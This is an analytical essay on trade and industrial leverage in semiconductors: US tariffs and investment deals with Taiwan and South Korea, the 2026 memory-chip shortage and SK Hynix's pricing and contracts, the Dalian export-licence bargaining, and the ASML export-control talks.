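The strength of this incentive depends on the tariff outside the quota, which Taiwan's government says will be at most 15 percent. At an invented price of \$10,000 a wafer, a firm that sold 250,000 wafers a year in America, built nothing there and paid 15 percent on all of them would owe \$375 million a year. With the new fab it would owe nothing. The deal is therefore worth \$3,750 for each wafer made in America, and the firm gains if making a wafer there adds less than that to its costs. At Lutnick's 100 percent the figure would be \$25,000, more than the price of the wafer. These sums assume the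 firm pays the tariff, but customers with no other supplier may end up paying most of it, which would give the firm less reason to move.

All of this is a discount on a tariff the United States has not yet imposed. In May 2026 Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, was still asking US officials to confirm the quotas, and individual firms had yet to negotiate theirs, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026). She hoped the tariff would come "not too soon". In late November the United States had still not published the wider chip tariff, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

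The investment pledge is loose too. Focus Taiwan reported Cheng as saying that it had no deadline and that the timing was up to the companies. It was unclear whether the \$250 billion included the \$165 billion that TSMC had already committed. If it did, only \$85 billion was new. The tariff threat probably got something out of Taiwan, but the \$250 billion figure is a poor measure of how much.

### Extending the terms to South Korea

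South Korea has no such quotas. The United States had not yet worked out its chip tariffs when the two countries made their trade deal in 2025, so Korean negotiators got only an agreement in principle that their terms would be no worse than other countries', as KBS World's *AS Tegaskan Pembebasan Tarif Semikonduktor untuk Taiwan, Korsel Siap Berunding* explains. In return, Korea promised \$350 billion of investment, with \$150 billion for shipbuilding and the rest not limited to chips.

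US officials now want chip investment on top of the existing package, Korean government sources told Korea JoongAng Daily. The newspaper expects the United States to apply the Taiwan terms to Korea. In September 2026 Lutnick confirmed that he wanted to tie foreign firms' tariff relief to investment in American chipmaking. The Korean president's office replied that nothing was final, according to The Korea Times' *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks* (2026).

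The terms suit memory makers poorly. TSMC benefits from being near its American customers, whereas Samsung and SK Hynix keep costs down by concentrating production in huge clusters. Moving those clusters would be expensive, and American data centres might pay for much of it through higher memory prices. A tariff on memory chips alone would also miss a lot of HBM, because TSMC packages it with the logic chip in Taiwan before it goes to America. To tax that memory, US officials would have to tax finished accelerators and servers, including those for data centres. Politico reported in August that they were considering a tariff on servers.

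In November the US Trade Representative turned to a different law, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. It proposed a total rate of 15 percent on Korean goods. The rate could rise to 25 percent if talks disappoint, compared with 20 percent for Japan and the EU, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion*. Much of the complaint concerned chips. Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (about \$300 billion) for four new fabs in south-western Korea, and the Trade Representative argued that state support for such projects could cause a glut.

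Yet Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reported that chips and servers are exempt from these tariffs. US officials are threatening Korea's other exports to change what its chipmakers build at home. This approach resembles the joined threats in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model, and it lets the United States apply pressure without making its own data centres more expensive.

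So far it hasn't worked. A senior Korean trade official said the government was not considering any abrupt policy change, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now*. But Korea has a lot to lose, since its trade surplus with the United States reached \$102.3 billion in the first ten months of 2026. The Trade Representative will hold a hearing on January 25, 2027, and has until March 11 to announce a final decision.

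### Why forbidding is easier than making firms produce

The main objection to the claim that governments have the last word is that they are much better at stopping things than at starting them. When ordered to, American chip toolmakers immediately pulled their engineers out of Chinese fabs, because the engineers only had to leave. A new fab takes years to build, and it needs trained staff and customers, which officials can't supply by threatening fines.

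Governments also hold back when the damage would fall on their own economies. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports an estimate from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology firms, that ending the tariff exemption for data centres would cost the United States \$90 billion a year and lead firms to cancel, delay or move about \$450 billion of planned capacity. The association has an interest in a high estimate, but officials seem to share some of the worry, because the review that would decide the exemption's future was due on July 1 and had not appeared by late August.

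A defender of state power can reply that a government can get a firm to build without ordering it to, by making building a condition of a permission the firm wants badly enough. Singh and Reuel suggest that states could restrain AI firms by cutting them off from the electricity grid, or by threatening to. Ireland's rule on new data centres already attaches a condition to grid access. The reply seems right where the firm has no good alternative, but it is weaker for a memory maker that can sell everything it produces and has many customers outside the United States.

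Conditions can also conflict. The Commerce Department wants SK Hynix to build in America but is holding up some of the money the company would use to do so. SK Hynix has considered investing \$45 billion in New York and planned to pay for part of it by expanding its memory plant in Dalian, China. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) discusses a Reuters report that the department has been reluctant to let the company install the American equipment it needs for the expansion.

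Enforcement also has gaps. News of US restrictions on HBM came out six months before they took effect in December 2024, which gave Huawei time to stockpile. Chinese firms have used Nvidia chips through companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had delayed putting Megaspeed on an export control list, although four parts of the US government had wanted it listed for months, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed has been accused of illegally shipping advanced chips into China, and has said there is no evidence that it did.

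Export controls can hurt their targets even when they leak. Allen estimated in late 2024 that they had limited SMIC's 7-nanometre production to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when the company had planned on hundreds of thousands. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money. I would give his remark some weight because he had no reason to flatter American policy.

 

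Members of Congress are trying to close some of the gaps. Three bills they want to add to the annual defence bill would require location-tracking technology in advanced AI chips, give Congress 30 days' notice before the Commerce Department licenses chip sales to countries such as China, and ban the servicing of key chipmaking tools there, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang's return lifts Korean chip shares*.

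Courts can take a policy tool away from a government. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. The administration opened its Section 301 investigations on March 11 (EY, *USTR initiates Section 301 investigations relating to structural excess capacity*, 2026) and needed more than eight months to propose replacement tariffs. The ruling delayed the government and took away some of its freedom of action, but officials could still use other laws for much the same purpose.

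Firms have mostly complied with direct prohibitions and bargained over everything else. Bargaining is easier for a firm when governments disagree about what it should do. South Korea's government wants SK Hynix to build at home, the US government wants it to build in America, and a Chinese state newspaper has urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. SK Hynix has pledged 400 trillion won to the Korean cluster and is also building a plant in Indiana.

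## The case that firms with scarce inputs set the terms: memory chips in 2026

The case for the power of firms starts from the fact that governments can't make a full factory produce more, even though they can fine a chipmaker or refuse it a licence. Once a supplier has sold everything it can make, each new order displaces another, so the supplier in effect decides who gets to build a data centre and who waits. Governments that want chips for their own industries then have to ask the supplier for them, much as customers do.

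Memory in 2026 is the strongest example. Cloud companies can rely less on Nvidia by designing their own accelerators, but that doesn't free them from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) those chips need. An industry source says in The Korea Herald's *As Intel challenges Nvidia, Korean memory-makers tighten HBM pricing power*, "You can diversify processors, but you can't diversify away from HBM." Google's and Microsoft's chips need HBM, and Meta planned to switch its next chip to it.

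### Why memory ran short

Memory makers cut the DRAM chips in an HBM stack from the same kind of silicon wafers as the memory in servers, laptops and phones. Each wafer they use for HBM is one they can't use for anything else. HBM also uses up wafers faster than ordinary memory does, because its chips are larger for the same capacity and a fault in one layer can ruin a whole stack. Suppose each layer has a 98 percent chance of working (an invented figure). The share of good stacks with $n$ layers is then

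$$0.98^n$$

which gives about 85 percent for 8 layers and 78 percent for 12. The maker of the 12-layer stacks would throw away more than a fifth of them, along with all the working chips inside. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, links shortages in several industries to AI's demand for HBM.

New factories can't add supply quickly. SK Hynix is building a cluster of chip factories, or fabs, at Yongin, south of Seoul. It has moved the opening of the first clean room, the dust-free hall that holds the machines, from May 2027 to February 2027. In June 2026 it cut 12 years from the timetable for the whole cluster, as part of a plan to spend 1,100 trillion won (about \$710 billion) in South Korea over the coming decades. Even so, it warned that supply would fall short of demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix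 accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). More money can bring a fab forward by months, or by years for the later phases, but it can't produce a working one by next quarter.

New fabs may also add less memory than they used to. According to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, SK Hynix's managers told analysts in October that HBM is more complicated to make and takes more resources, and that finer chip patterns now bring smaller gains in output.

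Some of SK Hynix's customers plan to stretch the supply by using memory stacks of 8 layers instead of 12, so that the same number of chips can go into 50 percent more accelerators. Each accelerator gets less memory unless the individual chips hold more, and the managers expect higher-capacity chips to make up a good part of the difference. This redesign takes much less time than building a fab and slightly weakens the memory makers' position, though buyers still need every chip they can get.

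### Higher prices and longer contracts

The figures below, from SK Hynix's third-quarter earnings release (SK Hynix, 2026), show how much the company gained from the shortage.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (trillion won) | 24.4 | 79.3 | 104.6 |
| Operating profit (trillion won) | 11.4 | 60.5 | 83.3 |
| Operating margin | 47% | 76% | 80% |

Subtracting profit from revenue gives operating costs of about 13 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025 and 21 trillion a year later. Costs rose by about 63 percent while revenue more than quadrupled, so most of the revenue growth must have come from higher prices. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the average price of the company's DRAM rose by more than 25 percent, while shipments grew by about 10 percent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*.

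The shortage also changed the contracts. Memory makers have often renegotiated prices every quarter, which left them exposed when the market fell. SK Hynix now has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, up from 10 three months earlier. The agreements typically run for five years and cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers put down deposits, which make backing out expensive. The company says it has effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, and that customers want more than twice what it can supply. That claim rests partly on orders still under negotiation.

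The new contracts protect buyers as well. Prices move with the market, but only within an agreed range. If the range were \$8 to \$14, for example, a buyer would pay \$14 when the market price reached \$20 and \$8 when it fell to \$5. TrendForce, a market research firm, found that such ceilings apply to nearly half of DRAM purchases. That was one reason it expected ordinary DRAM contract prices to rise by only 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. The sellers have given up some of what they could earn at the peak in return for protection in the next glut, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected the shortage to be permanent.

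Buyers without long-term contracts do worst, since they compete for what the big customers leave. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, reported that the long-term agreements were likely to worsen the imbalance. A month later Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cited industry sources who expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two or three quarters. This forecast probably describes what remains for smaller buyers, such as the firms that assemble memory modules for PCs, rather than the industry's total output, because TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing.

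Large cloud companies get the chips, but at a price that changes what else they can buy. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast that memory would take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total capital spending would grow by 50 percent. If they spend 100 in 2026, that implies:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
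|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 100 | 150 |
| Memory | 47 | 102 |
| Everything else | 53 | 48 |

Memory would absorb the entire increase, and spending on buildings, processors and everything else would fall by about 9 percent. The 2027 figure may prove too high, because TrendForce predicted in November that quarterly DRAM price rises would shrink to 0 to 5 percent by the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). SK Hynix, however, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Even if price growth slows, a memory maker, unlike a gallium refiner, can hurt its customers a great deal through higher prices without withholding supply.

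### Customers who offered to pay for the factories

By May 2026 some customers were offering to finance SK Hynix's expansion. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *SK Hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms*, some proposed investing in production lines that would serve only them. Others offered to buy equipment, including ASML's EUV machines, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Reuters could not establish which companies made the offers.

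SK Hynix was cautious. Two people told Reuters that such deals could tie it to particular buyers and oblige it to sell to them more cheaply. Another said the company had essentially no spare capacity to promise anyone. It also had little need for the money, because at the end of September it held 98.7 trillion won more in cash than it owed.

Samsung seems to have responded to its customers in a similar way. The Korea Daily's *Memory Semiconductor Shortage* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, proposed a long-term supply agreement to Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong. Lee said other companies were proposing the same and asked what else Musk could offer. Musk offered financial guarantees for a new Samsung plant, and Lee asked again. The story comes from an investor who says he heard it from Musk, so the details are uncertain. Industry executives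 also said some technology companies had housed staff right outside Samsung's plants to track deliveries daily.

These offers support the strong version of the case that firms set the terms. In most markets a customer with enough money can find a seller, but here some of the richest companies in the world offered to pay for the seller's factory, and the seller could still hesitate.

Memory makers also depend on continued orders from their AI customers. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) describes industry discussion of whether Samsung and SK Hynix should give those customers financial support. Doing so might protect future orders, but it would expose the memory makers to losses if the customers' investments failed.

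### Why the chairman of SK Group wants prices to fall

In July 2026 Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, the conglomerate that controls SK Hynix, told reporters that customers had asked for 60 to 100 percent more AI memory in 2027 than in 2026, and that no company would have meaningful new capacity that year. He may have overstated this a little, since SK Hynix has since said that the first phase of its Yongin site will begin full-scale operation in 2027. He also described "near-chaotic lobbying" for chips by foreign governments as well as customers (Moon, 2026, *South Korea’s SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*).

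Chey said foreign governments had begun to treat access to memory as a matter of economic security. He said companies were facing the pressure for now, but he expected governments to start pressing one another soon, with South Korea's among those under pressure. He didn't name the governments or say whether any had obtained chips by asking.

He also called memory prices "abnormal" and said they had to come down, for three reasons:

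1. High margins attract new competitors. He cited Musk's interest in making chips as an early sign. China's memory makers are further along: YMTC had already become the third-largest maker of NAND, the flash memory that stores data when the power is off, by the second quarter of 2026.
2. Dear memory shrinks the market, because makers of PCs and smartphones have to raise their own prices and sell less. TrendForce's finding that those firms had nearly reached the limit of what they could pay gives this some support.
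3. High prices invite political retaliation of the kind other Asian exporters have faced.

Chey's remarks are worth taking seriously because a seller's chairman does not usually complain that his own prices are too high. But he was also arguing for faster expansion, and he may have wanted to reassure governments that were losing patience. SK Hynix did not cut its prices afterwards, and three months later it reported its 80 percent margin. Chey wanted new capacity to bring prices down gradually, with SK Hynix owning much of that capacity.

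His remarks fit both sides of the argument. Governments had to ask for chips, as the case for firms predicts, but the head of the best-placed supplier thought that fully using its pricing power would eventually lead those governments to act against it.

### The bargaining over the Dalian plant

A factory in Dalian, in north-eastern China, was the clearest test of whether a memory maker could use scarcity to win a concession from a government. Solidigm, the American subsidiary that SK Hynix formed from Intel's former flash memory business, makes all its NAND there. *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (Blocks and Files, 2025) puts Dalian at about a fifth of SK Hynix's total NAND capacity, while the Chinese state-run Global Times repeats a Korean newspaper's figure of 30 percent of output.

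The plant uses American machines, so it depends on US export licences. When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it gave SK Hynix a one-year exemption for its Chinese plants (The Korea Times, *SK hynix exempted from U.S. export controls for 1 year*). In 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the exemption with Validated End User status, which let the company bring in American equipment indefinitely.

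In 2025 the department revoked that status, effective at the end of the year, calling it a "Biden-era loophole". SK Hynix now needs a new licence every year. Its 2026 licence limited how much equipment it could import, and the department said it did not expect to approve tools for expanding or upgrading the plant.

Annual licences make the company easier to pressure. A fab's owners expect to use it for many years, but they now have to return to the same officials every autumn, and the officials can ask for something each time. Dalian can keep running for now, but the ban on upgrades means its products will fall further behind. In 2025 Solidigm's chips had 192 layers of memory cells, whereas SK Hynix's newest NAND had 321, and more layers generally mean more storage per chip. Blocks and Files put the cost of new plants outside China at \$10 billion to \$20 billion.

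SK Hynix offered US officials a deal in which Solidigm would build a NAND factory in the United States if the Commerce Department let it install more American equipment in Dalian, according to an October 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. The equipment would go into Mod B, a building SK Hynix put up in 2023 but left largely empty when the memory market slumped. Extra production there would help pay for the American plant and supply customers while that plant was being built.

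The two sides disagreed about what counted as expansion. SK Hynix argued that it was only filling an existing clean room, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). US officials appeared to see more machines and more output in China, which the controls were meant to prevent. The company described the building accurately, but the officials had the better argument about the effect, because installing machines in unused space increases output.

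By early November, Solidigm's executives had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, still opposed any additional American tools for raising capacity, although his department had not formally refused the licence. The two sides were also negotiating a separate licence to maintain the existing plant in 2027. *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, gives these details and quotes Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, as saying that nothing would go ahead without White House approval. The South Korean government was reportedly working privately to get the equipment released, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China*.

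Solidigm said publicly only that it was considering locations around the world for a NAND fab and had made no decision. SK Hynix said American equipment was still reaching Dalian under the 2026 licence.

On December 4, New York officials announced that Solidigm had dropped its plan to spend \$45 billion on two plants in the town of Marcy, and possibly \$100 billion over time. The Jakarta Post's *SK Hynix drops plans for $45b chip factory in New York* (2026) reports that the company has given up its option to lease the site. The licence for the additional equipment had still not been granted that day.

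It is unclear whether the Commerce Department's delay killed the project. Solidigm has not explained its decision, according to WAMC's *Solidigm won’t build chip plant Near Utica* (2026). The governor's spokesperson blamed the Trump administration, but the governor had political reasons to do so. A source told Reuters that a slowdown in the NAND market had contributed. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027. A federal tax credit for new chip plants was also due to expire at the end of December.

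The market mattered even if the licence was the main obstacle, as an invented example shows. Suppose that filling Mod B would earn SK Hynix \$12 billion, and that a factory in New York would cost it \$8 billion more than the same capacity in Korea. Accepting both would leave the company \$4 billion better off. If falling prices cut the value of Mod B to \$6 billion, accepting both would lose it \$2 billion, and SK Hynix should refuse even if officials grant everything it asked for.

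The company's claim that it needed Dalian's profits to pay for New York is also somewhat doubtful. It had about \$74 billion in net cash at the end of September, more than the first \$45 billion of the project, and it planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. It does have expensive commitments in Korea, and it had suspended a plan to raise money by listing Solidigm on the stock market. But with that much cash, it probably wanted the Dalian licence for its own sake and used the New York plant to bargain for it.

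### What each side could withhold

Both sides had threats available, but the most powerful ones would have hurt the party that made them.

| Party | What it could withhold | Likely cost to itself |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | Equipment to fill Mod B | A \$45 billion investment in New York |
| US officials | Equipment to maintain Dalian in 2027 | Less storage for American data centres |
| SK Hynix | The New York factory | The Dalian expansion, and more exposure to US chip tariffs |
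| SK Hynix | HBM and DRAM for American buyers | Its largest customers and its signed contracts |
| South Korean government | Permission to make advanced memory abroad | US retaliation in trade or security |

US officials withheld the equipment for Mod B, and SK Hynix withheld the factory. There is no sign that either side tried anything harsher. The Commerce Department still allowed shipments of maintenance equipment, and SK Hynix kept supplying American customers.

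SK Hynix was also bargaining with a weaker product. The factory it offered would have made NAND, which was scarce when the talks began but may be in surplus in 2027. The company is strongest in HBM and server DRAM, which it has effectively sold for years ahead. In principle it could have made HBM supply conditional on the Dalian licence, much as a government links threats across different trades. But the Commerce Department doesn't buy HBM, so SK Hynix would have had to hurt buyers such as Nvidia and Google, and itself, in the hope that those buyers would lobby on its behalf.

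US officials may still get a memory factory by another route. In September SK Hynix was in exploratory talks with Intel about making memory in Ohio, possibly by leasing part of Intel's unfinished site, Reuters reported in *SK Hynix in talks with Intel about deal to make memory chips*, published by The Straits Times. Some cloud companies might join the venture to secure supplies. South Korea's trade ministry said the decision was up to the company, but that it would review any plan involving a "national core technology". Reuters' sources thought Seoul might oppose making HBM, or even ordinary DRAM, in Ohio. SK Hynix may therefore need Seoul's permission to make its best products in America, as well as Washington's permission to expand in China.

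### The industry's warning to Washington

In July 2026 SEMI, a chip industry trade group, warned senior US officials in a letter against steering memory prices or production. Bloomberg saw the letter, and Constantin (2026) summarizes it in *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*. SEMI argued that intervention would make the shortage worse. It asked officials to let companies keep signing long-term supply deals and to extend tax breaks that raise American output. It also proposed tax credits for consumers who face higher prices for phones and laptops.

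SEMI's argument against price controls is strong. A cap on memory prices would encourage buyers to order even more and give manufacturers less reason to add capacity. The argument is weaker if officials only want to redirect some of the chips, say from data centres to carmakers, because with every fab full, that would change who gets memory more than how much is made. SEMI's alternative, more long-term deals, would suit the industry and its biggest customers but leave even less memory for everyone else.

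The letter is evidence that scarcity had not put memory makers beyond the reach of US officials. The chip industry thought those officials might intervene and tried to dissuade them.

### What the memory makers have obtained

Strong evidence shows that memory chip makers have obtained higher prices, along with five-year contracts and deposits that customers would hardly have accepted in a normal market. The bargaining model in the second section predicts this outcome for a seller in a shortage.

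Memory chipmakers have kept some freedom to refuse government demands about where they build. SK Hynix has not agreed to build a fab in the United States, despite Lutnick's repeated demands, and Chey said the company would judge American sites on their merits. Its only confirmed American project is a \$3.87 billion packaging and research centre in Indiana. But turning down a government's request is easier than changing its policy. The Dalian talks were about relaxing a US export control, and US officials have so far relaxed nothing.

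Memory makers also benefit from the US tariff exemption for data centres, but US officials seem to have granted it to protect American buyers and could end it once chips become plentiful.

Memory makers have denied chips to many customers, but only because they didn't have enough. Nothing suggests that they used the shortage to keep a particular country or AI developer from competing. Chinese cloud companies have reportedly sought contracts with Samsung and SK Hynix that would run as late as 2035, though it is unclear whether they have signed any.

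The shortage has probably slowed AI by keeping the construction of AI data centres below what buyers wanted. The three memory makers did not intend this, and they are spending heavily to end the shortage. To slow AI on purpose, all three would have to leave factories idle for years while customers offered them record prices.

### Whether three competitors can act as one

The law makes a joint refusal very risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. It can apply to agreements made abroad if they have a direct and substantial effect on American commerce. Companies that break it face large fines and damages claims, and their executives can go to prison.

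Around the turn of the century, several memory makers fixed the price of DRAM sold to computer makers. In 2005 Samsung agreed to pay a US fine of \$300 million, and Hynix, now SK Hynix, agreed to pay \$185 million. Micron avoided a fine by cooperating with investigators. The chance to avoid a fine this way makes a cartel hard to hold together, since each member knows that another may confess first.

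The law doesn't stop each firm from reaching the same decision separately. In 2022 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit that accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of limiting DRAM supply together between 2016 and 2018. The buyers had shown that the companies behaved alike, but hadn't shown enough to suggest an agreement. The three firms are in a similar legal position if each decides, without coordinating, to sign five-year contracts and raise prices.

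In a severe shortage, memory makers may not need to act together to have leverage over their customers. If SK Hynix cut off a customer while Samsung and Micron had spare capacity, either of them could take the order. If all three were at full capacity, neither rival could take it without letting down another buyer, so one firm acting alone has much of the power that would normally require a cartel. It loses that power as rivals expand. Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 21 to 33 percent in a single quarter, which suggests that customers switch quickly when they can.

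A government could coordinate the firms more easily than they could coordinate themselves. South Korea already reviews exports of its core technologies, and Samsung and SK Hynix together had 83 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. American courts sometimes excuse conduct that a foreign government has ordered, so a public order from Seoul would carry less legal risk than a private agreement. But the South Korean government would then hold the leverage, and it depends on the United States for its defence. Micron, which operates under American law, could also sell to the customers the Korean firms had turned away, although its factories are already full, which would limit how much it could supply.

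## The case that dominance of the whole supply chain outweighs any single bottleneck

If the South Korean government ordered Samsung and SK Hynix to withhold memory from American buyers, it would be confronting the country whose companies design most accelerators and whose forces help defend South Korea. A third view starts from this problem and holds that leverage belongs to the state whose technology, market and alliances run through the whole supply chain. A country that controls one bottleneck can do that state real damage, but the state can retaliate almost anywhere else. It can cut off parts that the country needs, outbid it for its partners, or threaten its other exports and its security.

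The United States comes closest to dominating the whole supply chain. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, treats export controls on chip technology as the US government's most far-reaching lever over AI development abroad. Its potential authority over American companies that run data centres in other countries may rank second. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how US officials applied export controls to AI models in June 2026, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until officials lifted the order.

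Marciniak warns against calling this supremacy, because the United States relies heavily on Asian factories for chips, memory and packaging. The view therefore depends on the claim that although the United States needs other countries at several steps, each of them needs the United States at more steps.

### The talks over ASML's machines

Between 2022 and 2024, US officials pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling some of its machines to China. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* uses these talks to test whether a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage. Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior US and Dutch officials, coded their answers and compared them with the public record. ASML is a "most likely" case because it is the strongest chokepoint any middle power has, so if it gave the Dutch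 little leverage, weaker chokepoints should give even less.

The talks concerned deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which are an older type than EUV machines but can print chips down to 7 nanometres (nm). EUV machines had been under export control since 2019. The new rules sorted DUV machines by overlay, a measure of how far one printed pattern is out of line with the last, so a lower number means a better machine.

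| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US controls exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | US and Dutch officials reach an unpublished deal on DUV machines |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less |
| October 2023 | The US claims authority over ASML machines between 1.50 and 2.40 nm bound for advanced fabs, however small their American content |
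| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two of the best DUV models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adds the 1.50 to 2.40 nm range to its own rules, and the US claim lapses |
| December 2024 | The US applies the FDPR to ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

The Dutch government would not have acted when it did without American pressure, and the interviews support this. Acting was expensive. In 2024, 70 percent of ASML's DUV immersion sales came from China, and the company spent €16 billion on suppliers, most of them in the Netherlands or elsewhere in the EU.

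### Signs of Dutch leverage, and another reading of them

Parts of the record look like successful bargaining. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, at the expense of firms such as Lam Research. Alan Estevez, then a Commerce Department under secretary, called this a down payment to allies who wanted proof that America had "skin in the game". The Dutch took five months to turn the January 2023 deal into controls, and that September they issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly delivered 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, and its share of DUV immersion sales rose from 26 to 45 percent. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped Dutch ministers, who could tell China that Washington had forced them.

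Dylan concludes that most of this wasn't leverage, because the US and Dutch governments had agreed to the five months in advance as part of the deal. US officials would not have restricted American toolmakers unless they also expected to slow Chinese chipmaking. When the officials found out how much ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch soon revoked licences.

The size of the sales surprised the Dutch government. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, and a US official recalled that Wennink had blamed the Dutch government. On this evidence, the jump in sales looks like ASML taking advantage of a gap before it closed, and is poor evidence that the Dutch state had won a concession from Washington.

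### Why US officials held back

The United States could have used the FDPR against ASML from the start. One former US official described it as a "pistol on the table". Some former officials had worried that allies would respond by designing American parts out of their machines, but the United States waited mainly because the Biden administration believed in working with allies instead of coercing them. None of the former officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation, and several thought they should have moved faster.

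That silence about retaliation is the study's most important finding, but the evidence for it is thin. One author conducted and coded the interviews. The officials were recalling decisions from years earlier, and people may prefer to remember being generous to an ally rather than afraid of one. The American officials had all served in the same administration. The dispute was also over DUV immersion machines, which give ASML less leverage than EUV machines because Nikon makes them too. There is no sign that the Dutch ever threatened to withhold EUV machines, so officials had little reason to fear that they would.

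The study may also understate what the Dutch obtained. US officials left the FDPR unused for more than two years after October 2022, and ASML sold many machines in that time. Their restraint came from the value they placed on willing allies and had little to do with lithography, so a different administration could end it. Some members of Congress already want to bind allied equipment makers by law.

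### ASML's American parts and licences

A Dutch threat to withhold EUV machines would be hard to believe because ASML needs the United States in order to build them:

- It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.
- Its subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, builds the light source, which has over 450,000 components.
- Another subsidiary, HMI, in San Jose, develops the electron-beam tools that find defects on finished wafers.
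- Its largest research site outside Europe is in Wilton, Connecticut.
- The chips in its machines come from American designers or from American design software.

ASML's monopoly and its dependence on American technology both come from its access to American EUV research. In 1996 Congress cut funding for that research at the Department of Energy, and Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML joined, but trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. The consortium merged with a European one in 1999, and in 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company. That left ASML as the only lithography firm with access to the American patents.

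If the Dutch government stopped EUV deliveries, US officials could block supplies of the light sources ASML needs, and ASML would soon have nothing to sell. US officials could then extend the dispute to finance or defence. One interviewee found it hard to see the Dutch winning such an exchange.

A more promising Dutch threat would be to sell more to China. In *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*, Ghori argues that even a hint of softer Dutch controls would shift the balance overnight, because American policy towards China depends on those controls. This threat is more credible than a cutoff because ASML would gain customers. But it would only work on a US government unwilling to use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), and by December 2024 even the Biden administration was using it.

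### Three conditions for leverage

From this case Dylan draws three conditions that a middle power has to meet:

1. It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. It can withstand escalation, in the same trade or in other fields, for as long as the dispute requires.

The Netherlands meets the first condition with EUV machines. It probably fails the second, because a cutoff could destroy ASML, and it clearly fails the third. The conditions resemble three questions on the checklist in the second section, but they leave out whether the party can act as one. The events of late 2023 suggest that this belongs on the list, because a government that doesn't know what its own company is shipping will struggle to make threats on the company's behalf.

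### China's controls on rare earths and gallium

China is not a middle power, but it has cut the United States off from something American industry needed, which the Netherlands never tried to do. The result provides a test of the conditions.

In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for new American controls on chip technology. It doesn't seem to have changed much in Washington, where President Trump announced worldwide tariffs four months later.

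China's next move had a faster effect. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. Rare earths are 17 elements that manufacturers use in tiny amounts in cars, planes, weapons and chipmaking equipment. Within weeks carmakers were short of magnets and had to pause production at some plants, according to *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback* (Jackson, 2025).

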